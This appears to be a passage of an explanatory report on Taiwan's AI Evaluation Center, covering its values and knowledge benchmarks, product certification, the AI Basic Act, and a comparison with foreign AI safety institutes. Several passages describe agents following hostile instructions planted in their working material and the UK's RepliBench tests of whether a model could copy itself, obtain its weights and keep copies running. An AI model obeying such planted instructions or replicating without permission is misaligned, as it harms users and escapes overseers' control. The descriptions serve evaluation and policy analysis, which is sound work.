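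The argument against the Center's test is that a government should not decide which opinions are correct and then grade software that millions of people use on whether it agrees. Nobody prominent seems to have published this objection. The closest is a remark in the same Newtalk article by the unnamed director of a legislator's office. The director said that AI cannot decide for a society what kind of life its people want to share, and gave the death penalty, euthanasia, assisted reproduction and caning as examples. But the director was worried about political staff letting a chatbot make value judgements for them, not about ministries making them.

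Lin's rule confines the test to points of cross-party agreement, so it should leave out the death penalty, which Taiwanese people disagree about. If MODA follows the rule, the governing party cannot use the test to promote its side of a domestic argument, and this answers much of the objection.

The values questions depend on who decides that agreement exists. The release refers only to "a certain consensus" in Taiwanese society and cites no survey or vote. The parties may agree that the press should be free but disagree about what a regulator may do to a television station, so a small change in wording can turn a question about a shared principle into a partisan one. MODA's alignment assemblies were a suitable way to find out where people agree, but the release does not connect them with the values questions.

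For now, a company that dislikes its values score can ignore it. The objection would become much more serious if agencies bought only models with high scores, because developers would then have a financial reason to train models on the ministry's answers. Publishing the questions would let people judge whether they are fair, but it would also let developers train on them. The Center could avoid this by retiring part of the test each year and publishing the retired questions with the names of those who approved them.

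### Two independent benchmarks

TMMLU+ is a much larger exam that tests models in Traditional Chinese. iKala, a Taiwanese AI company that helped create it, describes it in a sponsored article, *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* (2026). The exam has 22,690 questions in 66 subjects, six times as many questions as the earlier TMMLU, and its makers presented it at a research conference in 2024. iKala says that researchers at Google and Meta have used it.

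With that many questions, the margin of error on a score of 98% would be about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone can download the test and repeat a result, which makes company claims easy to check. But because the whole test is public, the risk of contamination is greater. Version 1.1, released in September 2026, updates questions on law, society and government policy whose answers had changed. The answers to the Center's five-year-old exam questions could also become outdated, and a model that answered correctly under current law would then be marked wrong.

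TMMLU+ tests knowledge but not values. iKala also concedes that a model with a high public score can disappoint in a company's actual work. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is fair and applies equally to the Center's ranking. iKala is extending its own tests to agents that carry out tasks.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026) comes closer to the values test. It tested 17 models from the United States, France and China on 10 prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty, each in Traditional Chinese and in English, to see whether the language changed the answer. Only GPT-4o Mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, got full marks in both languages, though the study also tested far more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

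The bilingual design is an improvement on testing in Chinese alone. Foreign journalists, students and officials mostly ask about Taiwan in English, and a model tested only in Chinese could satisfy the Center while giving them a different answer. The ranking of individual models is less convincing. If all 17 models gave the desired answer 90% of the time, and each answer were independent, any one model would have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. There would be an 89% chance that at least one did, so GPT-4o Mini's perfect score may have been luck.

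The study also covers sovereignty, a subject that Lin's rule would largely exclude. Taiwan's main parties agree that Beijing does not govern the island, but they have long disagreed about how Taiwan should define its relationship with China. A benchmark that rewards one answer on sovereignty takes a position in that dispute, which independent researchers can do more freely than a ministry that promises cross-party agreement.

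### Tests for law, finance, education and medicine

MODA now wants to move from testing general models to testing specialised ones. Officials from the justice ministry, the education ministry and the financial regulator attended the September event, where the head of the Administration for Digital Industries said each ministry would supply the rules, institutions and expert knowledge of its field as a basis for the tests. Lin had already said in July that the Center would evaluate specialised models to meet industry's needs, according to Taiwan News. MODA's plans also include medicine, and the Meishi Journal guide says the Center runs its medical evaluations jointly with Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration.

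Testing models on Taiwanese law may turn out to be the most useful part of the programme. A question about the notice period in a Taiwanese employment contract has a right answer in law, so evaluators can mark it without establishing a social consensus. A model that gives the mainland's rule instead could cost someone money. The justice ministry's lawyers can write new questions whenever the law changes, which would also reduce contamination.

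The companies at the event, Yating, APMIC, Hon Hai's institute and 長聯科技, agreed that Taiwanese developers need not compete with the international giants at everything and could instead build products around local knowledge. Their customers would be banks, courts, schools and hospitals, which have more to lose from a wrong answer than someone using an AI assistant at home.

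## What a certificate means and how the Center differs from AI safety institutes

The Center's two main activities are ranking language models and testing whether AI products are trustworthy. The trustworthiness tests are based on the ten dimensions in the 2024 draft guideline. Companies that pass have advertised the result as a certification, which may overstate what the test establishes.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

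Suppose a company makes a kettle. A laboratory tests it by measuring how hot the handle gets. A certifying body compares the measurement with a safety standard and decides whether the kettle meets it. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifying body are competent to do this work, but does not assess the kettle itself.

The Administration for Digital Industries' draft guideline defines the terms in much the same way. Certification (驗證) is a body's assessment of written evidence about a product. Accreditation (認證) is formal recognition that a person or organisation can do a particular job. In everyday speech, though, Taiwanese people use 認證 for almost any official approval, so in a news story, a product's 認證 usually means certification or just a passed test.

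The guideline's management advice adds to the confusion by using the same two Chinese words to translate the engineering terms "verification" (checking that a system meets its specification) and "validation" (checking that it does what its users need).

The draft's definition of certification also lets the written evidence come from either a recognised laboratory or the developer. A certificate based on the developer's own documents would be much weaker, so a buyer should ask who ran the test.

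### Who does what in the two-level system

Under the two-tier plan, Tang expected the Center to specify the test items in the second half of 2024. ITRI opened Taiwan's first AI testing laboratory on 29 October 2024, and the National Institute of Cyber Security opened the certifying body on 15 November, according to *Day 15：台灣 AI 治理制度地圖* (熊熊工程師, 2026). This blogger's guide cites the Center's website and an ITRI press release.

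The laboratory tests a product and writes a test report. The certifying body reviews that report and the supporting documents, then writes an evaluation report (評價報告) on whether the product meets the scheme's requirements. The blogger says that people mean this evaluation report when they refer to the certificate. The Meishi Journal guide instead describes an "official evaluation certificate". This matters to a buyer because a report can describe a product's weaknesses, while a certificate may only confirm that it passed.

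The Meishi Journal guide divides the process into four steps:

1. The developer applies, submits product documents and receives a preliminary risk classification.
2. The laboratory connects to the product through its API, or installs the model offline if it is for a sensitive field such as defence.
3. The developer takes a free practice test with public questions.
4. The laboratory runs the formal test with confidential questions, and the cyber security institute reviews the results.

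Neither the free practice test nor the confidential question bank appears in the 2024 draft or in MODA's April 2026 report to the legislature. Both features are plausible, but the only evidence for them is one unreliable guide.

Two institutes divide the work, so the people who run a test don't decide whether the product passes. The division is incomplete, because both institutes helped to produce the guideline. MODA also subsidises the cyber security institute while promoting Taiwan's AI industry. These facts don't show that the reviews are biased, but they are a good reason to want an outside check.

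Accreditation would provide one. The Taiwan Accreditation Foundation (TAF) assesses laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, which includes requirements on impartiality. Its agreements with foreign accreditation bodies help Taiwanese results gain acceptance abroad. 熊熊工程師 explains TAF's role in the system but doesn't report that TAF has accredited either body for AI work. The Meishi Journal guide, last updated in March 2026, says the Center plans to obtain accreditation within two years.

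In the April 2026 report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs says that a new laboratory and certifying body for chip security have applied to TAF, but it mentions no such application for AI. There is thus no public evidence that the AI scheme has national accreditation.

### What APMIC's result tells a buyer

On 15 October 2025, APMIC announced that its ACE-1-24B model had passed the Center's trustworthiness test, and said it was one of the first Traditional Chinese models to pass. Its chief executive called the result a certification, and mashdigi's report used both "test" and "certification".

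The announcement doesn't list the dimensions that the laboratory tested. It mentions security, fairness and explainability as parts of the Center's framework, but doesn't say that ACE-1-24B passed a test on each. The Center's first tool had no automated test for explainability. APMIC also says that the model is easier to explain because it can write out its reasoning in steps, but this is a product claim, not a test result.

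The announcement gives no pass mark or expiry date either. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certificate to identify what it covers, the date the body granted it, and any expiry date. APMIC may have a document with these details. Without it, a buyer knows only that some version of the model passed some of the Center's tests by October 2025.

The certificate still has some value. A company that submits its model to an outside laboratory takes a risk that its competitors may have avoided, and a failed test could have revealed a problem before customers found it. But passing a general test gives little indication of how often APMIC's model would misread a banking rule, and the company markets it to banks, government agencies and manufacturers for work such as answering questions about regulations and analysing financial documents.

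APMIC also advertises that the model can connect to outside systems. Hostile instructions could reach the model through such a connection, and the Center's 2024 security test did not cover that route.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model will resist every attack. If the laboratory tried 200 attacks and the model resisted all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, would still be about 1.5%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, about 150 of 10,000 similar attacks on a bank's system would succeed. New methods of attack might succeed more often.

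A careful buyer would ask APMIC for the laboratory's report and check the model version, settings, test date and score on each dimension. If APMIC has retrained the model since the test, or if the buyer plans to train it further on its own documents, the buyer should ask for at least part of the test to be repeated.

It is unclear how many products have certificates. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says that by the end of 2025 the Center had finished testing 90 products and models submitted by companies. It doesn't say how many passed, or how many then went through the certifying body's review.

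The Center had also tested 77 open-source models from large international companies on its own initiative, which required no special access.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The guideline is voluntary, but Taiwan now has a general AI law. The legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it came into force on 14 January 2026. The Act has only 20 articles, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, and most of its duties fall on the government.

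Two articles concern the Center's work. Under Article 5, the ministry or regulator responsible for each field decides, in consultation with MODA, which uses of AI are high-risk. Those uses must carry a clear notice or warning. MODA and other agencies must provide or recommend tools and methods for evaluating AI, and consult industry, academics, civil groups and legal experts as they develop them. Article 16 makes MODA responsible for promoting a risk classification framework that fits international standards and helping other ministries write rules based on it.

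The Act itself doesn't require any company to take a test. For example, the health ministry could decide that software for sorting emergency patients is high-risk, which would trigger a requirement to display a warning. MODA would have to offer the ministry a method for evaluating such software, but hospitals or developers would have to use that method only if the ministry then wrote a rule requiring it.

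The government's August 2025 draft took a similarly light approach. *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a summary by the law firm TIPLO, describes a provision under which the government "may" set standards and verification mechanisms through laws or guidelines.

MODA issued the classification framework on 7 July 2026, effective the same day. According to CNA, it sorts 20 kinds of risk into three groups: flaws in a system's technical design, problems in how people operate and interact with it after release, and effects on society and the environment. The last group goes well beyond what a laboratory can find by sending questions to a model. Ministries are to list the uses of AI in their fields, assess the risks and then check whether existing law covers them.

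The Center's role under the Act is to help these ministries. MODA has offered them advice, technical support and testing, and wants to work with them on tests concerning children, gender equality, human rights and local suitability. The duty to consult could improve the values test in particular. MODA has not said who wrote that test's questions, but if it recommends the test to other ministries as a tool under Article 5, it will have to seek views on the questions from outside government.

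### Plans for 2027, international standards and exports

In its plan for 2027, *數位發展部116年度施政計畫*, MODA says it will promote a national system of AI accreditation and certification to help companies' products meet international rules. It also plans to organise an industry group to develop standards and a verification mechanism for AI products. The plan sets no target for the number of certificates and no date by which the national system should be working.

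The ministry's more concrete plans involve foreign testing bodies. The Center plans to help with a Taiwanese trial of UL 3115, an AI certification scheme from the American safety-testing company UL Solutions. A Taiwanese exporter might find a UL certificate more useful than one from the Center, because foreign buyers already know UL from electrical goods. The Center is also working with LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, to study how well models understand dialects and proverbs, and they plan to publish the results together.

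MODA also lists the US standards institute NIST among the bodies it is trying to connect its tests with. None of this is mutual recognition, in which a foreign authority would accept a Taiwanese result without repeating the test. In 2024, Timmy Lin said that the Center also planned to help private companies set up testing laboratories. 熊熊工程師 and the Meishi Journal guide still name only ITRI's laboratory.

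Digital minister Lin Yi-ching hopes to sell evaluation services and software for managing computing power to other countries. He told reporters in July 2026 that those countries' efforts to develop sovereign AI gave Taiwan a chance to do so, CNA reported. The September release adds that Taiwanese software companies could help other countries build models with local characteristics (邱).

The Taiwanese questions would be of little use abroad, but other countries could adapt the method. A Baltic government, for example, could use its own school exams to test language and social knowledge, then write questions on matters where its parties agree with each other and disagree with Moscow. It would probably first want to see the unpublished scoring formula and some evidence that the test predicts how a model behaves in ordinary use.

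A values test is also easier to abuse in a country without competitive elections. Lin's rule that the governing and opposition parties must agree offers some protection in Taiwan. If the opposition is weak or banned, a government could call its own positions a consensus and use the same software to enforce them.

### How other countries' institutes differ

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced models for serious risks. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, a month before Taiwan's Center began, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The table compares Taiwan's Center with five foreign institutes as they stood at the end of 2025.

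| Body | Main subjects | Access to unreleased models | What it publishes | Does it certify products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center | Local language, knowledge and values; product trustworthiness | No public evidence | Rankings, with few scores | It has a certifying body |
| UK AI Security Institute | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, loss of control, safeguards | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Research, testing software, some results | No |
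| US CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Guidance and selected evaluations | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods and practical guidance | Little public record | Guides and testing tools | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Safety across languages; testing methods | Little public record | Research and joint test reports | No |
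| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Risks of advanced AI; policy research | Little public record | Research and guidance | No; a separate body does |

The Center differs most sharply from the UK institute, whose RepliBench, published in 2025, tests whether a model could copy itself without permission. The institute's researchers divide this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights and keeping a copy running. They then let the model act as an agent and record which tasks it completes. The Center's published tests mostly check a model's answers to questions, so they could not detect this ability.

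There is no public evidence that the Center has tested any model for the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks on its own or escape human control. Its closest test, for prompt injection, measures whether attackers can misuse a product but not what the model could do for them if they succeeded.

The American comparison is less clear-cut, because CAISI has also tested models' political outlook. In its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This is close to what Taiwan's values test measures. But CAISI's evaluation also tested agents, and those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions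 planted in the material they were working with.

An institute can test safety in local languages. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The Center could similarly test how models respond to requests in Taiwanese Mandarin for dangerous or illegal help. Its local expertise could help it find failures that developers in other countries are likely to miss.

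Certification is more common outside the institutes than inside them. The UK institute is not a regulator and does not declare models safe. In South Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association issues certificates of AI trustworthiness, so it is a closer counterpart to Taiwan's scheme than South Korea's safety institute is. Japan's institute does some work on the subject through a group on conformity assessment, the general term for testing and certifying against a standard. The group published its annual report, *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書*, in April 2026.

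### Tang's claim to the broadest coverage

In the Center's early days, Tang claimed that it covered the broadest range of risks among its counterparts. Her claim was reasonable if breadth means the number of categories. The Center's list combines several foreign ones, as Tang explained, so it is longer than most of them. It includes qualities such as transparency and accountability, which the British institute's work on dangerous capabilities largely leaves out.

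It doesn't hold up as a claim about tests. The first tool covered five of the ten dimensions, some of them narrowly, and the later ranking covers language, social knowledge and values. None of the ten dimensions is specifically about dangerous capabilities either. A model that gave accurate, private and unbiased instructions for making a nerve agent could do well on several of them. The draft's "safety" dimension concerns what happens when part of a product fails, so it doesn't cover a model that gives such instructions without malfunctioning.

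### Taiwan's place in the international network

The safety institutes cooperate through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Taiwan was not a founding member, and MODA's April 2026 account of its international work on evaluation doesn't mention the network.

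Taiwan's diplomatic status is a more likely explanation for its absence from the network than the Center's focus on local products. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and intergovernmental bodies often exclude it for that reason. The local focus is unlikely to be the main reason, because Kenya joined without an established safety institute and the network's own exercises have covered language and culture.

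The Center is indirectly connected to AI safety institutes through its work with individual organisations. LNE is one of the bodies that make up France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, and NIST is the parent agency of CAISI. But the Center's joint project with LNE is about dialects and proverbs, and MODA mentions NIST when discussing standards and certification. Neither relationship has led to a public joint test of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) for dangerous capabilities.
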